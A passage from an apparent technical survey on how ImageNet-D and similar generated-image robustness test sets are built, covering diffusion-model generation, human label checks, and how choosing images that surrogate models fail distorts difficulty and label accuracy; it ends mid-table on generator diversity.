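The objects are limited to things that a person can safely pick up and turn. Barbu and colleagues began with a list of 420 household objects and dropped 107. Some were hard to move, such as beds, or unsafe to handle, such as fire alarms. Others were alive, raised privacy concerns, meant different things to different people, or were too rare in homes. Workers also could not damage anything, which rules out tearing a shirt or crushing a can on request. Because of these limits, ObjectNet barely overlaps with the animals and vehicles of ImageNet-9, so researchers cannot use the two sets to compare how a new background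 affects the same kinds of object. Barbu and colleagues planned to add controls for clutter, lighting and partly hidden objects in later versions, but these would not bring in animals or the outdoors.

Barbu and colleagues preferred photographs to simulation partly because they considered simulated images much easier for models than real ones. They said this about CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes, and gave no figures. It is unlikely to be true of artificial images in general, since ImageNet-9's pasted images lowered accuracy even when the background came from the right class. The claim also predates the text-to-image models that researchers now use to make test sets. If it holds for those models' images, a model that does well on a generated image of a bench in a pool might still fail on a photograph of one. Barbu and colleagues still recommended testing models on both real and simulated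 images, with and without controls.

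## How does a text-to-image model produce a test set?

Zhang and colleagues generated an image of a bench in a swimming pool by giving Stable Diffusion a short prompt that named the object and the place. CLIP misclassified the image as swimming trunks.

### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns by estimating the noise in spoiled pictures. During training, a program takes a captioned picture and mixes random noise into it:

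$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption $c$, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to make the squared error small:

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

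An accurate estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the picture. For example, if one value in the original is 0.5, the noise is −1, and $a_t = 0.64$, then the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network correctly estimates the noise as −1, the original value is (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. When the noise is heavy, many different pictures could have produced the same noisy version, and the caption narrows the possibilities.

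To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the picture, and the program removes part of that estimated noise, then repeats the process. The number of steps varies. *TrueFake* (2025), a collection of generated images, used 100 steps with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 28 with FLUX.1-dev, a newer model. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture throughout, and a decoder turns the final result into pixels.

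The early steps of generation mostly determine a picture's layout, while the later steps mostly determine how its surfaces look. To add snow to a generated picture, Dünkel and colleagues change only the later steps, so the objects stay roughly where they were.

Most systems also exaggerate the prompt's influence, a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and one without it, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and the program extends the difference between them:

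$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

When $w = 1$, the guided estimate equals the estimate with the prompt. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) set $w$ to 7.5 to generate images of ImageNet classes. At that setting, if the estimates for some value are 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, the guided estimate is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. Stronger guidance usually makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but vary less.

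### Joining a bench to a pool

A second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. At every step, each region of the picture can depend more on some of these vectors than on others, so "bench" can shape one area while "swimming pool" shapes the rest. The model doesn't need a training picture that contains both, because it can learn about benches from pictures of parks and about pools from pictures of hotels.

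The network estimates the noise for the whole picture at once, so in an image of a bench standing in water, the water around the legs and the light on the seat develop together. As a result, a generated image usually lacks the rough edge that cutting out an object and pasting it onto a background can leave.

How well a model recombines things depends on its training images. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small diffusion models from scratch on simple drawn shapes, so they knew exactly which combinations of features, such as colour and shape, the training data contained. Models trained on many combinations with few images of each did better than models trained on few combinations with many images of each. Stable Diffusion's training pictures are far messier, but they contain an enormous number of combinations, which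 probably helps to explain why it can generate a bench in a pool.

The same small models did much worse on values outside the range they had seen. After training on pictures of two to seven circles, they drew the right number an average of only 52.5% of the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine.

### Why part of the prompt can go missing

The prompt only shifts each noise estimate, and no step compares the finished picture with the words. What the network has learned about which things appear together also affects each estimate and can counteract the prompt. If the early steps produce something like a garden, the later steps are likely to refine a garden, even if the prompt includes the word "pool".

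Some combinations are very rare in the training data. *DOS* (2025) gives counts from LAION-400M, a collection of web images with captions. Of the captions that mention a crab or an octopus, 0.914% mention both. For a giraffe and a dolphin, which live in different habitats, the figure is 0.029%, or 11 captions out of 37,966.

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu et al., 2026) measured the effect on ten openly available generators. The study took 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, made a common counterpart for each, and used a vision-language model to score the pictures from 0 to 1 for whether both concepts were present and correctly related. The generators scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones. FLUX.2-dev, among the best of the ten, dropped from 0.99 to 0.90. Robustness tests need unusual pairings, which current generators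 mostly get right but fail on noticeably more often than familiar ones.

When a prompt mixes two environments, such as a snowy beach with waves, text-to-image models often draw only the more familiar one, according to *DCR* (2026).

Longer prompts are harder still. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2025) surveys generators that handle negation, counting or spatial relations separately but fail badly when a prompt combines them. GenEval 2, a test of how well generators follow instructions, has 800 prompts, with 100 at each level of complexity from 3 to 10 (*UniEvo-VL*, 2026). A bench in a swimming pool is near the easy end of that scale. *CAST* (2026) reports that FLUX.2-dev averaged at least 0.95 out of 1 on only 150 of the 800 prompts, and Qwen-Image-2512, another recent generator, on 93.

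If the generated image lacks the bench, it is out-of-class and its label is wrong. An image that lacks only the pool is still labelled correctly, but it tests a different background.

### ImageNet-D's prompts

Zhang and colleagues started from the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. For the nuisance factors, they took 547 words from Broden, an existing dataset of labelled visual concepts. They paired every class with every word in one of three templates.

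| Nuisance factor | Words | Template | Pairs with 113 classes | Images in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A *category* in the *background* | 52,884 | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | A *texture* *category* | 5,311 | 498 |
| Material | 32 | A *category* made of *material* | 3,616 | 573 |
| Total | 547 | | 61,811 | 4,835 |

The resulting prompts include "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather". Applied literally, the templates can also produce nonsense such as "a ladle made of painted", because "painted" is one of the materials. The prompts don't specify the viewpoint, the lighting, the size of the object or whether a bench is in the water or beside it, so Stable Diffusion 2.1 fills in these details.

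Each image's label is the object named in its prompt. This avoids labelling the images by hand, but it assumes that each image shows what its prompt asked for, which may not be true.

The images made from all these pairs form the image pool. Zhang and colleagues do not state its size, but in a separate experiment they trained a network on 111,098 generated images that their selection models had classified correctly. If those images came from the same pool, the pool held at least 115,933 images, nearly two per pair, and at most 4.2% of the pool reached the final set.

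Most of the reduction was deliberate. The researchers kept only images that were misclassified by all four surrogate models, the models whose errors decide which images stay in. This makes the test much harder. The final set has about 43 images per class on average, but a few classes have many and most have few. Even if no two images shared a pair, at least 92% of the 61,811 pairs would have no image.

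### Checking by hand

Selecting images that classifiers get wrong also collects the generator's mistakes. If the generator produces a picture of a ladle for the label "chair", almost any classifier will give an answer that doesn't match the label, so the image counts as a classifier error. People had to remove these mislabelled images.

Graduate students made the first pass through the images, aiming to keep those that were valid, showed a single class and were of high quality. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many images the students rejected, so readers cannot tell how often the selected images were out of class.

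The second round took place on Mechanical Turk. Zhang and colleagues showed each worker up to 20 images per task, with the name of the desired object, a short definition and a link to its Wikipedia page. Workers first saw two practice images with the correct answers. For each image, they then said whether they could recognise the desired object and whether the object in the image could be used as the desired object.

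Every task contained hidden checks of three types:

- An image that clearly showed the object, because several models had classified it correctly. The worker had to answer yes.
- An image of something else, such as a ladle when the desired object was a chair. The worker had to answer no.
- Two images that each appeared twice. The worker had to give the same answers both times.

The researchers discarded the answers of any worker who failed a check. The remaining 679 workers had completed 1,540 tasks, and their agreement on a sample of ImageNet-D images was 91.09%.

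There were too few of these tasks for ten workers to see every image, as Zhang and colleagues wanted. At 20 images each, the tasks come to at most 30,800 viewings, including the hidden checks, which is enough for ten workers to see at most 3,080 of the 4,835 images. The students' first pass therefore matters a lot for the images that the crowd did not see.

The 91.09% is also hard to turn into an error rate, because the paper doesn't define agreement. For example, 1,000 images could get ten answers each, with 9% of all the answers being "no". If the "no" answers are spread evenly across the images, a large majority accepts every label, and all the labels may be right. If they all fall on the same 90 images, everyone who saw those images thinks their labels are wrong.

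The hidden checks are easy, since anyone paying attention can tell a ladle from a chair. They catch careless workers, but a careful worker with a loose definition of "chair" would pass them all.

Neither question covers the nuisance factor, so an image of a bench on a lawn would pass both even if the prompt specified a pool. The students may have removed such images, but the criteria listed in the paper do not include matching the prompt's background, texture or material.

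### If it can be used as a chair

An image counted as valid if workers recognised the object or judged that it could be used as the named object. Zhang and colleagues added the second criterion because many of their combinations are rare in the real world, and an object made of an unusual material may not look typical of its class.

There is a reasonable case for considering an object's purpose when deciding which images to keep. People define many household objects by their purpose. A ladle is for serving liquid, whatever it is made of. A rule based only on appearance would tend to remove the strangest textures and materials, which the test set is supposed to contain.

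But objects of different classes can have the same use. People can sit on a bench as they would on a chair, and ImageNet-D contains both classes. If Stable Diffusion drew a bench when prompted for a chair, a worker could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and the image would keep the label "chair". A classifier that labeled it "bench" would then be marked wrong, although most people would agree with that label. The page defines a chair as a seat typically for one person, which guards against this to some extent. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many images passed on the second question alone. Reporting accuracy with and without those images would have shown whether the rule affects the results.

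### From taking pictures to judging them

Most of the labour for ObjectNet went into finding, posing and photographing objects. In ImageNet-D, software does that part.

| Job | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing classes and conditions | Researchers | Researchers, from existing lists |
| Producing the image | 5,982 crowd workers, at home | Stable Diffusion |
| Choosing what the instructions leave open | The worker | Stable Diffusion |
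| Checking the image | People, for every photograph | Graduate students, then 679 crowd workers on a sample |

At ten seconds per image, the 30,800 viewings would take about 86 hours, compared with roughly 2,400 hours of photography for ObjectNet. These totals overstate the saving, because ObjectNet is ten times larger and the 86 hours exclude the students' time. Per image kept, ImageNet-D would take about one minute of crowd work and ObjectNet about three minutes of photography.

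Judging what a generated image shows is also different from judging a photograph, because there is no real object behind it. A person who photographs a can opener from an odd angle knows that it is a can opener, so Barbu and colleagues could keep hard-to-recognize photographs from reliable workers. If viewers cannot tell whether a generated image shows a can opener, nobody else knows either, since the prompt records only what someone asked for. A careful maker of generated images therefore has to drop some that people find hard, although a photographer could keep equally hard photographs.

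### What generation costs

Zhang and colleagues give no price for their images, but a rough estimate is possible from other work. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 took around 20 hours to generate 20,000 images on one A800 graphics processor, or 3.6 seconds per image. At that speed, a pool of 115,933 images takes about 116 hours. If a processor rents for 2 dollars an hour, the total is about 230 dollars, or 5 cents for each of the 4,835 images kept. Stable Diffusion 2.1 may well be slower, but the cost would have to rise about tenfold to match what ObjectNet paid in wages per photograph.

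Commercial services can be much more expensive. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) reports spending about 260 dollars on 4,023 requests, or roughly 6.5 cents each. Those services altered existing pictures, so the price is only a guide. At 6.5 cents an image, the pool would cost about 7,500 dollars. That is 1.55 dollars per image kept, more than ObjectNet's wages per image, because the selection discards more than twenty images for each one it keeps.

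The computation required also grows quickly when prompts combine factors. ImageNet-D changes only one nuisance factor per image. Generating one image for every combination of class, background, texture and material would mean 113 × 468 × 47 × 32, or about 79.5 million, images and would take nine years on the same processor. *FailureAtlas* (2025) generated about 11 million images in a search for prompts that Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets wrong, and acknowledges that this took substantial resources.

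### Newer pipelines

Dünkel and colleagues (2025) control the strength of a change as well as its presence. With two separate prompts, such as "a picture of a" class and the same words followed by "in snow", the whole composition can change even if the starting noise is identical. They instead train a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each class and condition, and add it to the generator's own weights:

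$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

At $s = 0$ the picture is unchanged, and as $s$ rises, the snow gets deeper while the object stays roughly the same. The published set has 14 conditions at five strengths. It restores some of the control that ImageNet-C offers.

They also replaced most of the human checking with software. Two of their filter's four comparisons measure how well the image matches a text naming the class, and the other two measure how similar it is to its unaltered version. The filter removes an image if two of the four comparisons flag it. On images that people had labelled, it caught 88% of the out-of-class images and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A filter based on CLIP's text matching alone caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%.

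If 100 of 1,000 generated images did not show the intended class, the CLIP filter would keep 576 correct images and 10 incorrect ones, and the newer filter would keep 792 correct and 12 incorrect. About 98% of the images in each filtered set would be correct. But Dünkel and colleagues found that the CLIP filter tended to remove the hard images, which made a classifier look more robust than it did on the images people had approved.

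*GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) uses prompts that specify much of what ImageNet-D's templates leave to the generator. The set contains 60,000 small images in ten classes, made with three recent generators, mainly for studying how to detect generated images. Each prompt has separate slots for the subtype, action, scene, viewpoint and lighting. It begins with a varied opening phrase and ends with fixed instructions, such as to show a single main subject and no text. This structure also lets researchers compare what different generators produce from the same prompts.

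People still had to check the generated images for errors. Khan and colleagues found that HunyuanImage-3.0 sometimes produced bulls when prompted for bullfrogs. They added scientific names to the affected prompts and regenerated the images, but they warn that a few errors may remain.

Automatic checks can also go out of date. The original GenEval test uses an object detector and CLIP to decide whether an image matches its prompt. *EPIC* (2026) warns that this checker can fail to recognise correct images from current generators, even for simple prompts such as a photo of a backpack. A test-set maker who relied on such a checker would discard good images, and would need human reviewers to discover the error.

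## How much of the difficulty comes from selecting images that models fail?

Most of the images that Stable Diffusion generated for ImageNet-D were easy to classify. Before selecting any, Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on the whole image pool. (The name describes CLIP's image network, a large vision transformer that splits each picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels.)

| Images | Accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 |
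|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.64% |
| ObjectNet photographs | 66.91% |
| Image pool, backgrounds | 95.79% |
| Image pool, textures | 94.02% |
| Image pool, materials | 93.75% |

The pool pairs every class with every background, texture and material, yet CLIP scored about 20 points higher on it than on ordinary photographs, so diversity alone did not make the images hard. Part of the gap probably comes from ImageNet's labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that a third of the images show objects from more than one class. A model can therefore lose points for correctly naming an object in the picture. This probably happens less often with images generated from a prompt that names one object.

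The published ImageNet-D contains only images that four surrogate models all misclassified. Three are CLIP models (ViT-L/14, a version of it for larger images, and one built on a ResNet-50), and the fourth is an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. CLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller model that Zhang and colleagues did not use for the selection, scores 21.9% on ImageNet-D. They do not report its accuracy on the pool of images before selection, but on ImageNet it is only 7 points behind ViT-L/14, so the selection almost certainly accounts for most of the drop from about 95% to 21.9%.

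### A toy pool

A made-up pool of 100,000 images shows how selection can do this. Suppose 94,000 images are easy, and any model gets 1% of them wrong. Another 5,000 are hard, and any model gets 80% of them wrong. The last 1,000 have the wrong label, so every model's answer counts as an error. A model's accuracy on the pool is

$$0.94 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.01 \times 0 = 94.06\%$$

which is close to CLIP's. Now keep only the images that every surrogate gets wrong, and assume that the surrogates' errors are independent. Each surrogate removes 99% of the remaining easy images and 20% of the remaining hard ones, but none of the wrongly labelled ones.

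| Surrogates | Easy images left | Hard images left | Wrongly labelled images left | Share wrongly labelled | New model's accuracy | New model's accuracy without the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 94% | 95% |
| 1 | 940 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| 2 | 9 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 24% | 15% | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 2,048 | 1,000 | 33% | 13% | 20% |
| 8 | 0 | 839 | 1,000 | 54% | 9% | 20% |

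With four surrogates, about a third of the selected images have the wrong label. After people remove those images, a new model scores 20% on the rest, although it gets 94% of the pool right. That score is close to ViT-B/16's 21.9%, but this is not evidence about ImageNet-D because the example's inputs are invented. The example shows only that a model can score very low on images selected from a very easy pool.

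The share of mislabeled images in the selection depends heavily on their share in the original pool. If 2% of the pool were mislabeled instead of 1%, mislabeled images would make up about half of the selection. CLIP ViT-L/14 got only 4 to 6% of the actual pool wrong. Since it would seldom give an out-of-class image the label from its prompt, out-of-class images can't have made up much more than 4 to 6% of the pool.

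It is unrealistic to assume that the models' errors are independent. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites earlier work showing that models' predictions on ImageNet are more alike than independent errors would make them, and three of the four surrogates for ImageNet-D are closely related. If all four made the same errors, the last three would remove no images, and 17% of the toy selection would be wrongly labelled, as with one surrogate. The more alike the surrogates are, the closer the wrongly labelled share is to 17%.

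### Do the failures transfer?

Zhang and colleagues defend the selection by arguing that it also finds images that other models get wrong. They call an image a shared failure if several models misclassify it. Shared failures of the surrogates, the four models used to select the images, are transferable if target models also score low on them. Without transfer, the test set would reflect only the peculiarities of the four surrogates.

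To test this, they built image sets from the failures shared by one to eight surrogate models and ran three other models on each set: CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are multimodal models that answer written questions about images. The three models' accuracy fell as the number of surrogates grew, and the decline slowed after four, the number they used for the final set.

This is good evidence that the errors are not specific to the surrogates, but weaker evidence about what makes the images difficult. In the toy pool, a new model also scores lower as surrogates are added, because some images are harder than others for every model. All of the decline beyond two surrogates in that pool comes from wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues describe human checking as a later step, so out-of-class images may have contributed to the decline in their experiment too.

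*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a stricter definition, under which images transfer only if an unseen model does not do significantly better on them than the model used to filter them. ImageNet-D does not meet this standard, because the surrogates score zero on their shared failures. ImageNet-A comes closer. DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, scored around 2% on it, as Hendrycks and colleagues report, compared with 10.9% on ImageNet-D. But their selection was harsher, because they removed an image if either of two ResNet-50s classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

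### The same selection applied to photographs

As a control, Zhang and colleagues also selected ImageNet photographs by the shared failures of surrogate models and tested the same three target models on those photographs.

| Target model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
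| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

The ImageNet-D paper concludes that generated images can reveal new models' failures about as well as photographs can. But its control, a set of photographs selected because models failed them, also weakens the case that unusual backgrounds and materials made ImageNet-D hard. Nobody deliberately put the objects in these photographs in unusual places, yet selection alone cut ViT-B/16's accuracy by 57 points, more than the 46-point drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-D.

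The many wrong labels in ImageNet complicate the control. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) applied ImageNet-D's selection rule to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and checked the labels of the images it kept against Volkov and colleagues' new labels. The rule kept 10.8% of the images, and 41.4% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. The rule therefore kept about 40% of the wrongly labelled images but only about 7% of the correctly labelled ones.

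Zhang and colleagues do not mention removing wrong labels from their selected photographs. If 41.4% of the photographs were wrongly labelled and ViT-B/16 got none of those right, its accuracy on the rest would be 11.09 / 0.586 ≈ 18.9%, not far below its 21.9% on ImageNet-D. This estimate is rough, since Guo may have used different classes and ResNet-50 weights, but it suggests that correctly labelled photographs selected in the same way are about as hard as ImageNet-D.

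Selecting images that models fail does find some that are hard for other models even when correctly labelled. Guo tested 36 models on the 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of 66 other classifiers got wrong. The 36 models averaged 22% accuracy, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. They averaged 44% on the 444 photographs that two independent relabellings confirmed as correctly labelled and showing only that class. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out scenes with several kinds of object, but 44% is still far below the models' 79% average on the full validation set.

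Guo points out that the replay on photographs cannot measure how accurate the labels in the published ImageNet-D are, because people checked those labels. Audits of two other selected sets show that the effect of such checks can vary widely. In a sample of 200 ImageNet-A images, one annotator judged 10% of the labels to be wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet itself, but could not decide on 60 of the images. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Its makers also removed some doubtful images, but 32% of the ImageNet photographs in the set still had no correct label among the accepted answers.

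### Scores on the final set

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 classifiers and 5 multimodal models on ImageNet-D. Six of the classifiers are enough to show the pattern.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 32.34% | 12.64% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.18% | 34.41% | 14.40% |
| ViT-B/32 | 65.02% | 27.59% | 8.07% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14% | 34.79% | 12.00% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48% | 42.89% | 21.96% |
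| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 54.87% | 21.90% |

The 17 classifiers other than CLIP scored between 7.43% and 14.40% on ImageNet-D, while the three CLIP target models scored about 22%. The ImageNet column probably covers only the 113 classes in the test, because a ResNet-50 scores 65.82% in that column and 76.1% on all 1,000 classes.

ResNet-101 and CLIP ViT-B/16 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP ViT-B/16 is 9 points ahead on ImageNet-D. Selecting images that the surrogate models fail should, if anything, have put it at a disadvantage, because three of the surrogates are CLIP models. Research on language models suggests that this disadvantage can be large. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four sets of language questions with each of 18 models in turn. A model usually fell several places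 in the ranking when it was tested on a set filtered with the same pretrained model. CLIP's lead over classifiers trained on ImageNet is therefore one of the more trustworthy results from ImageNet-D, and the order is the same on ObjectNet.

Comparisons within the CLIP family are less reliable. On the texture images, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 33.33% and ViT-B/16 scored 22.89%, although ViT-B/16 is the better model on ImageNet. The two models may handle textures differently, or ViT-B/16 may make errors more like those of the surrogate, ViT-L/14. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

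### Choosing between two answers

The multimodal models' scores look much higher, mainly because these models were tested in an easier format. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the format still matters for anyone who quotes them.

| Multimodal model | Background | Texture | Material | All of ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 71.81% | 72.48% | 72.50% | 71.96% |
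| LLaVA | 52.89% | 40.53% | 36.28% | 49.65% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.31% | 67.27% | 67.08% | 71.95% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna-13B) | 75.91% | 64.56% | 60.39% | 72.90% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Hermes-Yi-34B) | 68.77% | 46.67% | 54.11% | 64.76% |

A multimodal model can describe an object in many different words, which makes its answers hard to score against a fixed list of classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked models to choose the main object in the image from two options, the correct class and one wrong class. Random guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA's overall score of 49.65% is no better than guessing.

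A simple correction treats a model as knowing the answer for a share $k$ of the images and guessing on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1$$

After correcting for guessing, MiniGPT-4's accuracy of 71.96% is about 44%. Its 88.77% on ImageNet is about 78%, if the test format was the same. The drop is then 34 points, twice the 17 points that Zhang and colleagues report.

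LLaVA scored 40.53% on textures and 36.28% on materials, too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be chance. With 498 texture images, guessing has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so 40.53% is more than four standard errors too low. LLaVA was systematically choosing the wrong answer. The wrong option was the incorrect class in which CLIP ViT-L/14 had the most confidence. CLIP had misclassified every image in the set, so it had preferred this option to the correct one each time.

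LLaVA also uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as its image encoder. That network was one of the surrogates used to select the images, so LLaVA is likely to be biased toward the same wrong answers. The shared encoder cannot fully explain LLaVA's failures, because LLaVA-1.5 uses the larger-image version of the same network, which was also a surrogate, and its accuracy stayed well above 50%. Still, LLaVA's results are not good evidence that the failures transfer to unrelated models.

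Giving models answer options can also overstate how well they name objects without them. *DatBench* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports that turning multiple-choice questions into open ones lowered multimodal models' measured capability by up to 35%. For both reasons, MiniGPT-4's score of 72% and CLIP ViT-B/16's score of 21.9% do not belong in the same ranking.

### Training methods that help on ImageNet-C

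Zhang and colleagues tested three other ways of altering training images. Like DeepAugment, each lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C but did not raise its accuracy on ImageNet-D.

| Training method | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-D accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.74 | 10.22% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 78.45 | 8.81% |
| AugMix | 74.70 | 8.75% |
| ANT | 76.74 | 10.09% |
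| DeepAugment | 70.31 | 9.37% |

The differences on ImageNet-D are small. ANT's deficit of 0.13 points is about 6 of the 4,835 images, and AugMix's deficit of 1.47 points is about 71. These results suggest that none of the methods helped, but the deficits are too small to conclude that any did harm.

The surrogate ResNet-50 would get every image wrong if it were tested again in the same way, so it matters whether the ResNet-50 in the table is the same version. Zhang and colleagues do not name the surrogate's weights, and researchers use several versions that differ in training. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the table scored 10.22%, so either it was a different version or something else differed between selection and testing, such as the list of classes it could choose from. Its score falls between those of ResNet-34 (9.68%) and ResNet-101 (12.64%), as one would expect of a model that was not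 the surrogate. The results therefore show no clear sign that the selection penalised this network more than other ResNets.

The selection could still hide a real improvement if a new training method mostly corrects errors that the CLIP surrogates don't all make. Suppose an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 1,000 pool images wrong and the new method corrects 200 of those errors, a gain of 20 points on these images. If the CLIP surrogates all fail on only 250 of the 1,000, and the new method corrects just 5 of those 250, the final set shows a gain of 2 points.

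Some changes do improve results on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, a newer type of network, did better on all three parts of the set when it was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ImageNet-A, where altering the training images helped by a few points at most and better network designs helped more. But they had also selected images that ResNet-50s failed, so their result does not rule out a selection effect.

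Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C does not accurately represent real robustness in their setting. Their results support only the narrower claim that these four methods do not help with images that several CLIP models also get wrong. Testing the five networks on a random sample of the pool would show whether the methods help with unusual backgrounds in general.

### Finding failures and estimating error rates

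A selected set is an efficient way to find errors worth studying. CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket, which suggests that it relied on the setting. Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to some ImageNet-D images. It often returned photographs with a similar background, or of an object usually found with that background, instead of photographs of the object in the ImageNet-D image. A researcher looking for such errors in the unselected pool would have to go through about 20 correctly classified images for each one.

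The set is also reasonable for comparing models that are about equally unrelated to the surrogates, if the labels are good. But when scores are very low, small differences can change how the models rank. Phang and colleagues found that rankings changed depending on which model did the filtering, especially when that model was strong. Their filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparisons depended heavily on disputed answers.

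A selected set cannot show how often a model fails, even on images like those in the pool the set came from. ImageNet-D contains at most 4.2% of its pool, and CLIP ViT-B/16 classifies 21.9% of ImageNet-D correctly. Its accuracy on the whole pool could therefore be anywhere from about 1%, if it got all the remaining images wrong, to about 97%, if it got them all right.

The set also cannot show which nuisance factor is hardest for models. In the pool, CLIP ViT-L/14 made fewer errors on the background images (4.2%) than on textures (6.0%) or materials (6.3%), but in the final set, 19 of the 20 classifiers scored lowest on the background images. The pool figures come from only one model, but they show that the order of difficulty after selection can differ from the order before it.

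A random sample from the pool of images would give a much better estimate of the error rate. If people checked the labels of 1,000 randomly chosen images and a model got 5% of them wrong, the standard error would be only about 0.7 percentage points. The estimated error rate would apply only to this set of images, in which a bench is as likely to be in a swimming pool as in a park.

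## Does generation remove the limits, or move them?

Generating images from text removes the limit that Zhang and colleagues found in the older synthetic sets, but it creates others that are harder to notice. The makers of a test set can now show a bench in a swimming pool without a photograph of a pool, but they still have to think of the pool, and the generator must have learned from existing pictures what pools and benches look like.

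Generation makes a test set easier to expand. Describing a new background in a few words gives ImageNet-D 113 new prompts, one per class, and each prompt can produce any number of different pictures.

In one sense, however, ImageNet-D's conditions also come from existing images, because its makers took the words for them from Broden's labels. ImageNet-D therefore lacks any kind of place that nobody labelled for Broden. This limit is easy to remove, because anyone can generate images using other words.

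The limits that come from the generator's own training are harder to avoid. What Stable Diffusion draws depends on what was common in its training pictures, even though it does not paste pieces of them together and so its images do not contain extracted attributes as ImageNet-9's do. The makers of ImageNet-9 could look through all 4,050 backgrounds to see what was missing, but the user of a text-to-image model can rarely do the same.

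### What the generator fills in

When a prompt leaves something open, such as the design of a chair, the generator tends to supply whatever usually went with the prompt's words in its training data. Marwood and colleagues saw an extreme case when Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced pictures of the performer Drake for ImageNet's class "drake", which means a male duck. They reworded the prompts for 105 of the 1,000 classes to fix ambiguities.

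People checking generated images can easily remove a picture of a musician from a set of duck images, but they are less likely to notice that a set of correct chair images contains only the usual kinds of chair. Suppose 5% of real chairs have some unusual design, but the generator includes it in only 1% of its chair images. ImageNet-D has about 43 images per class. A random sample of 43 real chairs would lack the design 11% of the time, and a set of 43 generated chairs would lack it 65% of the time, although no single image would look wrong.

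Lei and colleagues found that generators also fail more often on rare combinations. If checkers remove the failed images, a test set loses the most images from the rare combinations it was made to contain.

Strong guidance narrows the images further. Raising the guidance strength $w$ has roughly the effect of drawing images $x$ in proportion to

$$p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$$

where $p(x)$ is how common such an image is in the training data and $p(c \mid x)$ is how strongly the image suggests the prompt $c$. Suppose plain chairs and odd chairs are equally common, and $p(c \mid x)$ is 0.9 for the plain ones and 0.6 for the odd ones. With $w = 1$, 40% of the generated chairs are odd. With $w = 2.5$ the share is 27%, and with $w = 7.5$ it is under 5%.

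Marwood and colleagues measured the diversity of three generated sets, two of which used the same prompts at different guidance strengths, so the scores show this effect. The table lists those scores beside the accuracy of a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs.

| Images | Diversity (× 10⁻⁵) | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 2.98 | 80.8% |
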